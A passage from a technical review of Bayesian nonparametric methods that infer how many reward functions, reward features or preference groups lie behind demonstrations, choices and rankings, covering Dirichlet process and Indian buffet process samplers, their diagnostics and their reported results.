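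The paper reports that the sampler found three groups in all runs, but it also describes the chain on the second grid reaching three groups between sweeps 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merging the blue-lover with the black-lover. A chain that reaches three groups but doesn't stay there does not support a count of three. The evidence needed is the share of sweeps with three groups after the chain has settled, which the paper doesn't give.

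Running the sampler in parallel led to the most spurious groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several workers, let each one run a sweep, and merged the results, treating two groups as the same only if every weight agreed to within 0.000001. A typical proposal moves each weight by about 0.01, so after one accepted proposal a group no longer matches its copy on another worker. With 16 workers, the number of groups rose to between 16 and 18, although the 20 trajectories came from only two experts, and the adjusted Rand index fell to 0.035. Eight workers ran fastest, at 4.8 times the speed of a single worker, but the index was still only 0.14. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest updating all the weights in one central process, which would prevent this error.

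Katupilla and Lakshminath's formula for opening a new group draws one random weight vector and compares its fit with that of the existing groups. Neal explains that a sampler of this kind can go wrong when a trajectory is alone in its group, if it discards the group's well-fitting weights before drawing new ones. The group is then likely to vanish at the next update, and the chain converges to the wrong distribution. Katupilla and Lakshminath name as their basis an algorithm from Neal's paper that avoids this by keeping the old weights as a candidate, but their formula doesn't show that step, so it needs to be checked too. Choi and Kim's update is safe because the current reward function always appears in the acceptance ratio.

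### Subgoals, maximum entropy and other variants

A driver who goes to a petrol station and then home violates the assumption that each trajectory has one reward function. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bernard Michini and Jonathan How, drops this assumption by using a mixture model that groups individual observations. Each group has a positive reward at one subgoal and zero elsewhere. Only states that the demonstrator visited can be subgoals, so the sampler can solve one planning problem per visited state in advance and none afterwards. On a grid of 400 states, this preparation took 15.3 seconds. Each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 for ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, so the method took less total time after about five iterations.

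In one test of the subgoal model, the demonstrator visited four places in a loop and ended where it had started. The model found all four places, while three methods that fit a single reward function never settled on a policy that matched the demonstrations. However, the model counts stages of a task, so it can find four subgoals for one person with stable values, or the same subgoals for two people with different values. The printed formula for updating a subgoal also contains an error, because it adds the likelihoods of a group's observations where it should multiply them.

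*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on this approach by tying subgoals to regions of the state space or to parts of the demonstration. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also lets the reward function change from step to step, but it uses a fixed number K of reward functions. In exchange, each one has a closed-form solution in every round of EM.

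*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) replaces the Boltzmann-rational model of behaviour with a maximum-entropy one. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns a probability to each action separately, so the probability of a whole trajectory depends partly on how many choices the person faced along the way. Maximum-entropy methods avoid this by assigning probabilities to whole trajectories according to their total reward. The paper's method maximises the entropy of the trajectories within groups while minimising the entropy of the groups' shares of the demonstrations. The second entropy is zero for one group and 0.69 for two equal ones, so minimising it favours few groups. The method finds one best grouping and gives no posterior over the number of groups.

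The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions in two ways, picking up and inspecting each one or rolling several at once to look for blemishes. It found two groups in most runs and one in a few. It consistently lost less value than Choi and Kim's method, but the difference in sorting was small. Out of 12 blemished onions, the expert removed four by careful inspection, the new method three and Choi and Kim's two. When inspecting onions one at a time, the robot sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion, because the learned weight on the feature meant to prevent this was too low.

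The computation needed for planning limits all these samplers in large or continuous environments. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) therefore clusters trajectories before learning any rewards. A neural network places similar trajectories close together, a graph algorithm finds the clusters without a preset number, and ordinary reward learning runs once per cluster. This outperformed a neural method that needs the number in advance. But because the clusters are based on behaviour, two people who want the same thing and pursue it differently may end up in separate clusters, so the number of clusters can exceed the number of value systems. Mone and colleagues accept this, since they define a mode by its strategy as well as its aim.

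### Checking the sampler

The main danger is that the chain gets stuck. Suppose a trajectory of 40 steps sits in a group whose reward function gives its actions a typical probability of 0.7. A random draw from the prior that gives them 0.5 has a likelihood lower by a factor of (0.5/0.7)^40, so the sampler accepts it about once in 700,000 proposals. Yet the group's reward function may be a compromise between two kinds of people, and splitting the group would greatly raise the posterior. To reach that split by moving one trajectory at a time, the sampler has to pass through arrangements that fit badly, a weakness that Neal describes for this family of samplers. Split-merge moves, which divide or join whole groups in a single proposal, can help, and Katupilla and Lakshminath list them as future work.

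Hastie, Liverani and Richardson (2013), in *Sampling from Dirichlet process mixture models with unknown concentration parameter*, found that the starting number of groups can influence the final answer, especially in real data, even when the sampler works well on simulated data. Samplers have more trouble adding groups than removing them when the signal is weak, so Hastie et al. recommend starting with more groups than the chain is likely to end with and comparing runs from several starting points. For reward models, a natural start is one group per trajectory, each with a reward function fitted to that trajectory alone. A second chain can start with everything in one group. If the two chains disagree about the number of groups after warm-up, neither count is reliable enough to report.

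Agreement between chains does not prove that they have converged. The guide to the R package *PReMiuM* (2013) says that no method can guarantee convergence, and it looks for signs of non-convergence by plotting the number of groups and comparing runs that start with different numbers of groups. A converged chain can still give the wrong number, because the posterior count under a Dirichlet process can exceed the true number even with unlimited data.

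Individual reward weights are harder to monitor. The group labels are arbitrary, so the coin collectors may be group 1 in one sample and group 2 in another. This label switching makes the average of "the reward function of group 1" meaningless. Groups can also appear and disappear between samples. *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) explains that standard diagnostics for the parameters then require separating the samples by number of groups and checking each set on its own. Monitoring quantities that don't depend on labels, such as the number of groups, the log-likelihood of all the data and the predicted actions on held-out trajectories, avoids both problems.

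The usual tool for summarizing the grouping itself is a co-grouping table, which gives the share of samples that put each pair of trajectories in the same group. Suppose two of four samples group trajectories 1 and 2 and leave 3 apart, differing only in their labels, a third groups 2 and 3 and leaves 1 apart, and the fourth groups all three. The entries are 0.75 for trajectories 1 and 2, 0.5 for 2 and 3, and 0.25 for 1 and 3, and swapping labels changes none of them. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Clustering Longitudinal Gene Expression Data* (2016) describes several ways to turn such a table into one final grouping. Its analysis of real data used three chains, each with 15,000 discarded samples and 60,000 kept. Runs that long are rarely practical for reward models, which makes it more important to compute the table separately for each chain and compare. In the three-expert ObjectWorld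 run, a chain that kept merging and separating the blue-lover and the black-lover would show intermediate values for pairs across those two experts, which readers could not see from a reported count of three.

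## Building an unknown number of reward features from demonstrations

The grouping methods take the reward features as given and infer the number of reward functions. Choi and Kim's feature-construction model instead assumes one expert with one reward function and infers the features, so the number of value dimensions is the number of columns in the feature matrix Φ.

A designer supplies yes/no indicators called *atomic features*. The model joins these with "and" and "not" into *composite features*, and the reward is a weighted sum of the composites. A weighted sum of the atomic features is often too simple. For example, a driver might like speed except near police cars. With one weight for "fast" and one for "near police", being near police lowers the reward by the same amount at every speed. Adding a third feature, "fast and near police", lets the model penalize speed only near police.

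### The four unknowns

With M atoms and K composites, the model has to infer:

- **Participation**, x_m: whether atom m is in use at all.
- **Membership**, Z_mk: whether atom m belongs to composite k.
- **Negation**, U_mk: whether composite k requires atom m to be true or false.
- **Weight**, w_k: how much composite k adds to the reward.

A composite is true in a state if all its participating members have the required values. The table Z has an Indian buffet process prior, each negation is a fair coin flip, and the weights are independent. Each atom participates with an unknown probability κ, which has a Beta(β₁, β₂) prior. The expert acts according to the Boltzmann-rational model.

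Each atom can appear in a conjunction unnegated, negated or not at all, so M atoms allow 3^M conjunctions. The 31 atoms in one of Choi and Kim's tests allow over 600 trillion.

The rows of Z are atoms rather than demonstrations, so the prior number of columns depends on the designer's list of atoms. But the number of columns overstates the number of features. A composite whose members are all off has no conditions, so it is true everywhere and adds the same reward to every state, which doesn't affect behaviour in a task without an end point. Excluding these empty composites, the prior mean number of composites is α·H_n, where n is the number of participating atoms. At α = 1, the mean falls from 5.4 to 2.1 if only four of 128 atoms participate. Two columns can also hold the same conjunction, so a builder should count only distinct, non-empty conjunctions.

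### One sweep of the sampler

For each unknown in turn, the sampler compares how well the possible values fit the demonstrations. Let L be the likelihood of all the demonstrations.

For participation, the odds of on against off are L_on·(β₁ + n) to L_off·(β₂ + M − 1 − n), where n is now the number of other atoms that are on. The paper prints M where it should have M − 1, which slightly favours off. For negation, the odds are the likelihood ratio.

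The odds that an atom is in a composite rather than out of it are L_in·c to L_out·(M − c), where c is the number of other atoms in the composite. With M = 128 atoms and one already in the composite, the prior odds against a second one joining are 127 to 1. But 50 trajectories of 20 steps contain 1,000 actions, so an atom only has to raise the probability of each action by 0.5% on average to make the odds even. Irrelevant atoms can therefore get in fairly easily.

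New composites come from a separate proposal. For atom m, the sampler draws a number of new composites from a Poisson distribution with mean α/M. Each contains only atom m, with a negation and a weight drawn from their priors, and the sampler accepts them with probability

min{1, L_new / L_old}

Longer conjunctions form later, when other atoms join. The paper's text gives the Poisson mean as α/m, but its algorithm correctly has α/M.

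A more serious problem is that the printed proposal only adds composites. The membership step skips any composite that has no other members, so nothing ever removes one and K can never fall. An implementation should use the standard version of this move, in which the proposed composites replace those that contain only atom m, so drawing zero new composites deletes the old ones.

Finally, the sampler proposes a random normal step for each weight and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of likelihood times prior. With 128 atoms and five composites, a sweep includes about 1,400 proposed changes. Each change that alters the reward requires solving a new planning problem, but many changes, such as changing the membership of an atom that is off, don't alter it.

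To choose actions, Choi and Kim average the reward over all samples. They can't average the features, because the number of features varies between samples, so they show the features from the most probable sample. Their feature counts are therefore point estimates. They don't report the posterior distribution of the count or the value of α.

### Results on a grid, a highway and taxi routes

The first test compared the method with FIRL and GPIRL in ObjectWorld, on a 32 × 32 grid where 30% of moves go in a random direction. The reward is 1 within 3 squares of colour 1 and 2 squares of colour 2, −2 if only the colour 1 condition is met, and 0 elsewhere. FIRL, from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also builds conjunctions, but only one of its features can be true in any state. GPIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning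 with Gaussian Processes*, learns how relevant each supplied feature is and gives similar rewards to states whose relevant features are similar. It doesn't produce a list of composite features.

Choi and Kim's model found four features, while FIRL found 21. Their model's expected value difference was lower than FIRL's on both the training grids and new ones, and about the same as GPIRL's. When the expert acted at random 20% of the time, their model did better than both.

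In the highway test, the expert drove as fast as possible but avoided the two highest speeds within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. The 31 atoms covered speed, lane and the distance to the nearest police or civilian car and motorcycle. The model again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL.

The last test used real data from 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The atoms described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way status and turn angle. The other two reward-learning methods received all the atoms as ordinary features.

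| Method | Turns predicted (%) | Route distance predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.2 |
| Weights set from how often drivers meet each feature | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 0.2 |
| Maximum-entropy method, atoms only | 80.3 ± 0.7 | 42.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bayesian method, atoms only | 85.0 ± 0.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Composite features | 86.3 ± 0.2 | 48.7 ± 0.7 |

Composite features gave the best predictions, but they account for little of the improvement over the shortest path. The Bayesian method with plain atoms already beats the shortest path by 7.9 points on turns and 14.0 on routes, and composites add 1.3 and 1.8. They add little because six of the nine learned features are single atoms, such as "hard left turn" with a weight of −2.40, and only three are conjunctions.

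Reading the weights one at a time can mislead. Choi and Kim infer that drivers prefer primary streets (−0.11) to highways (−0.27). But a two-way primary street also has the feature "not a highway and not one-way" (−0.41), which brings its total to −0.52 or lower. A driver going straight on a one-way highway with a 30–40 mph limit gets only −0.27. Highways have a lower total only when the limit is above 40 mph, which subtracts another 1.38.

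Budhraja and Oates tested Choi and Kim's method again on small grids in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They call it consistently better than GPIRL, although GPIRL did better in one of their four settings, an ordinary decision process in which actions never fail. GPIRL was also the fastest method in all four. On a 4 × 4 grid, the share of states where Choi and Kim's method picked a wrong action rose from 23% with one goal to 50% with four. Combining the samples with a neural network instead of averaging them gave 25% and 47%, so averaging caused some of the loss with several goals.

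### Adding up the ObjectWorld weights

The true ObjectWorld reward needs two composites, because one on/off feature can't produce three reward levels. The model returned four:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, and colour 3 within 9 |
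| 0.51 | colour 3 not within 9 |

The first two are exactly the right features. The third applies only where the second already does, and both the third and the fourth involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. Adding the weights that apply in each case gives the learned reward:

| Position | True reward | Learned, colour 3 within 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
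| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Not near colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Only the ratios matter, because multiplying every reward by a constant is the same as making the expert more reliable. Near colour 3, the ratio of penalty to reward is −2.19, close to the true −2. Farther away it is −1.21, or −1.34 after subtracting the 0.51 that every state there receives. The learned reward therefore makes the penalty too small far from colour 3. It also gives a slight preference, which the expert doesn't have, for staying away from colour 3.

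These errors probably have little effect on the training grid. If it has several scattered objects of colour 3, most squares are within a distance of 9 from one, where the ratio is nearly right. An agent can also stay on a rewarding square indefinitely, so crossing a penalised square to reach it is usually worthwhile at either ratio. The errors would matter more on a grid with few objects of colour 3.

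Four is twice the correct number of value dimensions, so a low expected value difference is not evidence that the count is right. The two correct features are also not the only possible pair, since assigning −2 to "near colour 1" and +3 to "near both" gives the same reward.

### The limit set by the supplied atoms

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (Hahn and Zoubir, 2017) describes Choi and Kim's Indian buffet process method as feature selection rather than feature learning. This slightly understates what the method does, because it can produce features, such as "fast and near police", that are not on the designer's list. "Construction", the word in Choi and Kim's title, is more accurate.

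If two states have the same value for every atom, they also have the same value for every conjunction of atoms, so they receive the same reward whatever K is. For example, two streets may have the same type, speed limit, lanes and one-way status, but only one passes a school. If drivers avoid the school, no number of composites can represent that preference, and the model may instead put the penalty on an atom that is common near schools. The atoms listed for the taxi test also leave out traffic and the length of each road segment, which may be one reason the model missed half of the route distance.

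Conjunctions can represent any reward that depends only on the atoms, since the model can use one conjunction for every pattern of atoms, but it may need a great many. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) tested this in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Binaryworld, a grid of red and blue squares. The nine atoms give the colours of a square and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Choi and Kim's method did poorly even though it had every relevant atom, while a neural network learned the reward well.

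Wulfmeier and his co-authors put the number of conjunctions needed at 2⁹, or 512, but 252 are enough, because 126 patterns have four blue squares and another 126 have five. That is still far more than the buffet prior's mean of 2.8 features for nine atoms at α = 1. If the designer had supplied the atoms "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", two features would have been enough. The same reward can need two features or hundreds, depending on which atoms the designer supplies, so an inferred count can't be interpreted without the list of atoms.

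### Learning features without supplied atoms

Several later methods drop the list of atoms, but they usually lack either a reward function or a count of its features. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) sorts states into an unbounded number of regions, each with its own distribution over actions. The number of regions shows how finely the expert distinguishes between states, but the method infers no reward function. Regions are not value dimensions, because an expert who turns left in one region and right in another may be heading for the same goal.

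*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* restores the reward. Its subgoals are single states, so it needs no atomic features. But a reward attached to one square can't be carried over to a new map, while a feature like "near colour 1 and near colour 2" applies wherever those colours exist.

Hahn and Zoubir came closest to learning both the features and how many there are. In their model, each observation is a weighted sum of hidden patterns plus noise, and each pattern favours certain actions. An Indian buffet process prior governs which sensor readings belong to which pattern. Because the sensor readings are the rows in the buffet process, a higher-resolution sensor raises the prior number of features, just as a longer list of atoms does for Choi and Kim.

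In simulations with 18 true features and little noise, the inferred number of features was off by four on average. Hahn and Zoubir then used laser scans from a car in city traffic, turned into grids of 21 × 65 cells. The model found 31 features in a traffic jam and predicted 74% of the driver's actions, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common action. The scans are a tenth of a second apart, so a random split puts near-copies of the test scans in the training set and makes the test easier.

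The 31 features are also not 31 values, because the model learns a policy and no reward, and most of the data it fits are scan readings. There were so many readings that the driver's actions had almost no influence on the features until Hahn and Zoubir multiplied the log-likelihood of the actions by the number of readings.

Neural methods learn a reward but don't infer the number of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) learns hidden features together with the reward, because the supplied features may miss what matters. In one experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave their network only the raw positions of objects. With enough demonstrations, it was nearly as accurate as it had been with hand-made features. The designer fixes the size of such a network, and its hidden units don't obviously correspond to separate values.

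Another approach is to ask a person for the missing feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot estimates how well its known features explain a person's input. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes how the person does this. To show that a mug should stay away from a laptop, the person starts the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away, and the robot learns a feature that falls from about 1 to about 0 along the path. The robot adds features one at a time, and the person knows what each one means. The threshold affects how many features are added, as α does in a buffet prior, but careless input can also trigger a request when no feature is missing.

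Recent work uses language models to write the features. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might want from a task. They keep the objectives that the environment's observations can measure and write each one as a Python function. This method makes a designer less likely to forget an atom, but it still leaves out any value that the sensors can't detect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert trajectories and uses a language model to search for a whole reward function in code. The Binaryworld reward, which requires counting, would take only a line or two of code. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accepts features from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model, but still assumes that a set of candidate features exists before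 reward learning begins.

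## Inferring features and groups from choices and rankings

Models of simple choices between options don't need to represent later consequences, so the sampler never has to solve a planning problem. Each likelihood is a short sum, and the sampler can evaluate thousands of candidate feature tables in the time one update takes on a large decision process. A value dimension is a feature of the options in the pairwise choice models below, and a group of people with similar preferences in the ranking models that follow.

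### Elimination by aspects

Görür and colleagues based their choice model on elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. Each option has a set of on/off features, which Tversky called aspects, and each feature has a positive weight. To choose, a person picks a feature at random, with heavier features more likely, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option is left. Picking a feature that both options in a pair share discards neither, so only the unshared features matter:

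P(i preferred to j) = u_ij / (u_ij + u_ji)

Here u_ij is the total weight of the features that i has and j lacks. If the two options have identical features, the probability is 0.5.

If each option has a single feature that no other option shares, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the feature's weight as the reward. When options share features, u_ij depends on which option i is compared with, and in general no fixed reward per option can reproduce all the choices.

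Tversky's example is a traveller who likes a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome equally. A second travel agency offers the same two trips with a small bonus. She always takes Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, but the bonus hardly affects her choice between the cities. Bradley-Terry can't describe her. If Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris 199 times in 200, and the plain trips are equally popular, Bradley-Terry implies that Paris with the bonus also beats plain Rome 199 times in 200. Under elimination by aspects, with a weight of 1 for each city and 0.01 for the bonus, Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris with probability 0.01/0.01 = 1 and plain Rome with probability 1.01/2.01, or 0.502. (Görür and colleagues print 0.52, which would take a bonus of about 0.08.)

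### Sampling features and weights

The feature table has an Indian buffet process prior with the options as rows, and each weight has a Gamma(1, 1) prior. The model also assumes that 1% of choices are random. Without this assumption, the correct feature table would have a probability of zero if the traveller even once chose plain Paris over Paris with the bonus by mistake.

The sampler goes through the options one at a time. For option i, it does the following:

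1. For each feature that other options have, it switches the feature on or off for option i, with the same odds that Choi and Kim use for putting an atom in a composite.
2. For features that only option i has, it sets up five slots. Any such features that already exist keep their weights, and the sampler fills the remaining slots with weights drawn from the prior. It then computes the posterior probability of all 32 on/off combinations and draws one of them.

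After going through all the options, the sampler proposes a random change to each weight and draws a new α. Step 2 keeps the existing weights among the candidates, which avoids the error Neal describes for Dirichlet process samplers.

The five slots limit how many features an option can have that no other option shares, but they don't limit the total number of features, because other options can later take up these features. Each extra slot doubles the computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Discrete Latent Variable Models for Unsupervised Learning* (Görür, 2007) replaces the slots with slice sampling, an exact method that randomly chooses how many unused features to consider in each round. In tests on 120 simulated data sets, the best version moved through the posterior as fast as a standard sampler that works only with algebraically convenient priors. Slice sampling is the better choice for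 a new implementation.

Because the 2006 sampler sometimes got stuck, Görür and colleagues gave each option one permanent feature of its own, whose weight can shrink almost to zero, and used the buffet process for the other features.

They tested the model on 100 simulated choices for each of the six pairs of trips. It found features that only the two Paris trips share and features that only the two Rome trips share. But it split the bonus, a single shared feature in the simulation, into two features of similar weight, one for each trip that included it. Both versions give the same probability for every pair, so they could not be distinguished from the choices. The permanent features also made this split likely, because each trip with a bonus already had its own column that could represent it. As a result, the model inferred at least four features, while the simulation had three.

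### Nine celebrities

The real data came from a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Rumelhart and Greeno. People saw pairs of celebrities and said which one they would rather talk with for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. They formed 36 pairs, and the published scores imply about 234 answers per pair. Görür and colleagues left out each pair in turn, fitted the models to the other 35 and scored the models' predictions for the missing one.

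| Model | Negative log-likelihood per pair |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 17.57 |
| Bradley-Terry | 4.66 |
| Elimination by aspects, 12 inferred features | 4.50 |
| Elimination by aspects, 15 inferred features | 4.31 |
| Hand-built tree, 12 features | 3.95 |
| Buffet process, number of features inferred | 3.92 |
| Observed frequencies (best possible) | 2.89 |

The hand-built tree has one feature for each celebrity and one for each profession. The buffet process model predicted about as well without being given the professions. Its lead of 0.03 means it gave the missing results about 3% more probability than the tree did, but the paper reports no error bars. Its lead over Bradley-Terry is 0.74, or about twice the probability. Even so, Bradley-Terry achieves 88% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the buffet process model achieves 93%.

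The feature counts differ much more than the predictions do. The buffet process model used 30 to 50 features on average, depending on which pair was left out, and the professions were not visible among them. The prior on the count can't explain these high counts, because with nine options and a Gamma(1, 1) prior on α, the prior probability of 30 or more features is about 1 in 9,000.

Görür and colleagues argue that the poor scores of the models with 12 and 15 features strongly support a nonparametric prior, since nobody can know beforehand how many features are needed. But the tree also has 12 features and predicts almost as well as the buffet process model, so 12 well-chosen features are enough. A fixed model with 40 features might also have matched the buffet process model, but the paper doesn't test one.

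They answer the problem of interpretation by saying they want the choice probabilities, "not the 'true' features". Görür's thesis adds that the posterior can still predict choices, rank the options and measure how similar they are. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict choices among the same nine celebrities, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how many values lie behind the choices. The features also don't extend to a tenth celebrity, because the model has no information about a new option until people have compared it with others.

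### Adding knowledge of which options are alike

The ordinary buffet process treats all options alike, so a feature shared by two politicians is no more probable beforehand than one shared by a politician and an athlete. Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012), in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, change this by placing the options at the tips of a known tree. Every path from the root to a tip has length 1. A feature starts switched off at the root, and along a branch of length t it switches on with probability

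1 − (1 − π)^t

where π is the feature's popularity. Once it is on, every option further along that branch has it. Each option still has the feature with probability π overall, but related options tend to have it together.

In the celebrity tree, each profession splits off from the root, and individuals split off from their profession at a distance ℓ from the tips. For a feature with π = 0.2 and a tree with ℓ = 0.1, if one politician has the feature, another politician has it with probability 0.91 and an athlete has it with probability 0.2. At ℓ = 0.5, the probability for the other politician is 0.58. At ℓ = 1, the tree has no effect and the prior is the ordinary buffet process.

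Miller and colleagues used simulated choices rather than refitting the real celebrity data. They simulated 15 feature tables from the tree with ℓ = 0.1, then between 1 and 1,000 choices for each pair. The prior with the correct tree predicted held-out pairs better than the ordinary buffet process at every sample size except 1,000, where all the models did about equally well. With the correct tree, the estimated choice probabilities showed the contrast between the three professions after one choice per pair, whereas the ordinary buffet process needed more than 100.

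The tree also reduced the number of features. In an example with five choices per pair, the model with the tree inferred a feature table close to the true one, while the model with the ordinary prior used many more features and still predicted less well. Miller and colleagues had merged identical columns and dropped those with weights below 0.1, so duplicate columns don't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from the prior itself, since at α = 1 the expected number of features is 2.0 with this tree and 2.8 without it. Some of the extra columns may also reflect uncertainty about which features are right, because the tables were averaged over many samples.

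Knowing which options are alike can therefore replace a lot of data. It also changes the inferred number of features, so when there are few choices to learn from, a low count may reflect the tree more than people's preferences. In these simulations, the tree was correct by construction. Setting ℓ = 0.5 still beat the ordinary prior, which suggests that the strength of the relationships need not be exact, but no test used a tree that grouped the wrong celebrities together. In practice, the tree would have to come from a known classification or from separate data, such as similarity judgments. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Features From Similarity Judgments* (Navarro and Griffiths, 2006) infers features directly from such judgments.

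### One population or several kinds of people

Görür points out in the thesis that the choice model ignores who made each choice. This affects what its features mean. Suppose that half the travellers love Paris and the other half love Rome, and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of 20 for the favourite city, 0 for the other and 5 for the bonus. In the pooled data, Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris 99.3% of the time, while every comparison between the cities splits evenly. This almost exactly matches the pattern of Tversky's single traveller. A model of pooled choices would explain it with shared features, even though every traveller here follows Bradley-Terry.

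A model can separate the two explanations only if the data record which choices came from the same person. Rankings provide this information because one person's ranking contains many comparisons.

### Grouping college applicants with Plackett-Luce

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Each item has a positive weight, the exponential of its reward. A person picks the top item with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and picks the next from what is left:

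P(ranking) = Π_i w_i / (total weight of the items not yet ranked)

For three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the ranking in order of reward has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

*Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences* (Caron, Teh and Murphy, 2014) applies a Dirichlet process mixture of nonparametric Plackett-Luce models to Irish college applications from 2000. Each of 53,757 applicants ranked up to ten of 533 degree programmes. The length of the lists helps identify the groups, since very short rankings can leave the groups in a Plackett-Luce mixture undetermined (*MoPLEx*, 2026).

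Caron and colleagues allow for an unlimited number of groups and, because colleges keep adding programmes, an unlimited number of programmes. If each group drew its own infinite list of programmes independently, no programme would ever appear in two groups. Any two applicants who listed the same programme would then have to share a group, and the model would put applicants into a few huge groups. To avoid this, they have all groups draw their weights from a common parent list. A parameter φ sets how closely the groups follow the parent. A larger φ may favour more groups, so α may not be the only prior setting that affects the number of groups.

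The sampler treats each ranking as the order in which programmes arrive, with each programme's arrival time drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the programme's weight. This gives rankings exactly the same probabilities as the Plackett-Luce model. If the sampler also draws the gaps between arrivals, each programme's weight has a gamma distribution given those gaps, so the sampler can draw the weights directly instead of proposing changes and rejecting many of them.

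The final grouping had 26 groups with more than ten members. Of these, 25 had between 1,225 and 3,325 applicants, and the other was a mixed group of 47. Some groups share a subject, such as medicine, law or construction, and others share a place, such as Cork or Galway. Computer science has one group for Dublin and another for the rest of the country. The model put medicine and law, the programmes with the highest entry requirements, in separate groups. Many people in Ireland believed that applicants chose by prestige, which would have put the two together.

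In *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models*, Meilă and Chen (2012) analysed the same applications with a different model, which measures how far each list departs from its group's central ranking. They set the concentration parameter α to 100 to get a finer grouping. This value gives a prior mean of about 630 groups. Caron and colleagues had inferred the parameter in their own model and found values between 2 and 5.

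| | Caron and colleagues | Meilă and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in total | about 35 | 177 |
| Groups with at least 1% of applicants | 25 | 27 |

The second column describes one of Meilă and Chen's four runs, in which 114 of the 177 groups had a single member. The runs used two models of behaviour and two very different values of α. The total number of groups differed by a factor of five across the runs, but every run had between 23 and 27 groups with at least 1% of the applicants. With this much data, the number of groups above a stated size is far more stable than the total. Results may be less stable with smaller data sets. In ten trials on rankings of jokes, Meilă and Chen found between four and nine groups.

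### Grouping people with the Mallows model

The Mallows model gives each group a consensus ranking ρ and makes other rankings less probable the further they are from it:

P(R) = exp(−(θ/n)·d(R, ρ)) / Z

Here n is the number of items, d is a distance between rankings, θ is the precision, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. One common distance is the footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved. If the consensus ranking of three films is A, B, C and θ = 3, that ranking has a probability of 0.75. Each of the two rankings that swap a pair of neighbours has a distance of 2 and a probability of 0.10, and each of the remaining three has a distance of 4 and a probability of 0.014.

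A Mallows group has an order of preference but no rewards, so it doesn't show whether A is slightly or vastly better than B. Two groups can also share a consensus ranking and differ only in precision.

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, put a Dirichlet process prior on the groups. (They write θ as α and the concentration parameter as ψ.) Each round of their sampler has three steps:

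1. It proposes a small change to each group's consensus ranking and precision, and accepts or rejects it.
2. It draws a new group for each person. An existing group has a probability proportional to its number of other members times the Mallows probability of the person's ranking. A new group has a probability proportional to α/n!.
3. If a person gave only some comparisons or a partial ranking, it updates a full ranking for that person that agrees with them.

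The 1/n! in step 2 is the probability of the person's ranking averaged over all possible groups. Every consensus ranking is equally likely beforehand, so every observed ranking is equally likely too, whatever the precision. Samplers for inverse reinforcement learning have no such simple formula for this average. When a person starts a new group, its consensus is drawn from near that person's own ranking.

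The probability of starting a new group still depends on α. Suppose nine people form the group with consensus A, B, C in the example above, and a tenth ranks the films C, B, A. The existing group has weight 9 × 0.014 = 0.12 and a new group has weight α/6. The tenth person starts a new group with probability 57% if α = 1, and 3% if α = 0.025, the value that Zuccato and colleagues used in their simulations.

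### Simulated rankings and film ratings

The simulations had 100 people, divided into groups of 50, 25 and 25, and 30 items. The second group's consensus ranking was the reverse of the first's, and the third's was the first's with its two halves swapped. In one version each person ranked their top items, about eight of them, and in the other each answered about 30 random comparisons of the 435 possible. Zuccato and colleagues generated 30 data sets of each kind. For comparison, they fitted mixtures with two to six groups and looked for a bend, or elbow, in a plot of how far people were from their group's consensus.

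| Data | Method | Three groups | Wrong number | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top items | Dirichlet process | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Top items | Elbow plot | 17 | 7 | 6 |
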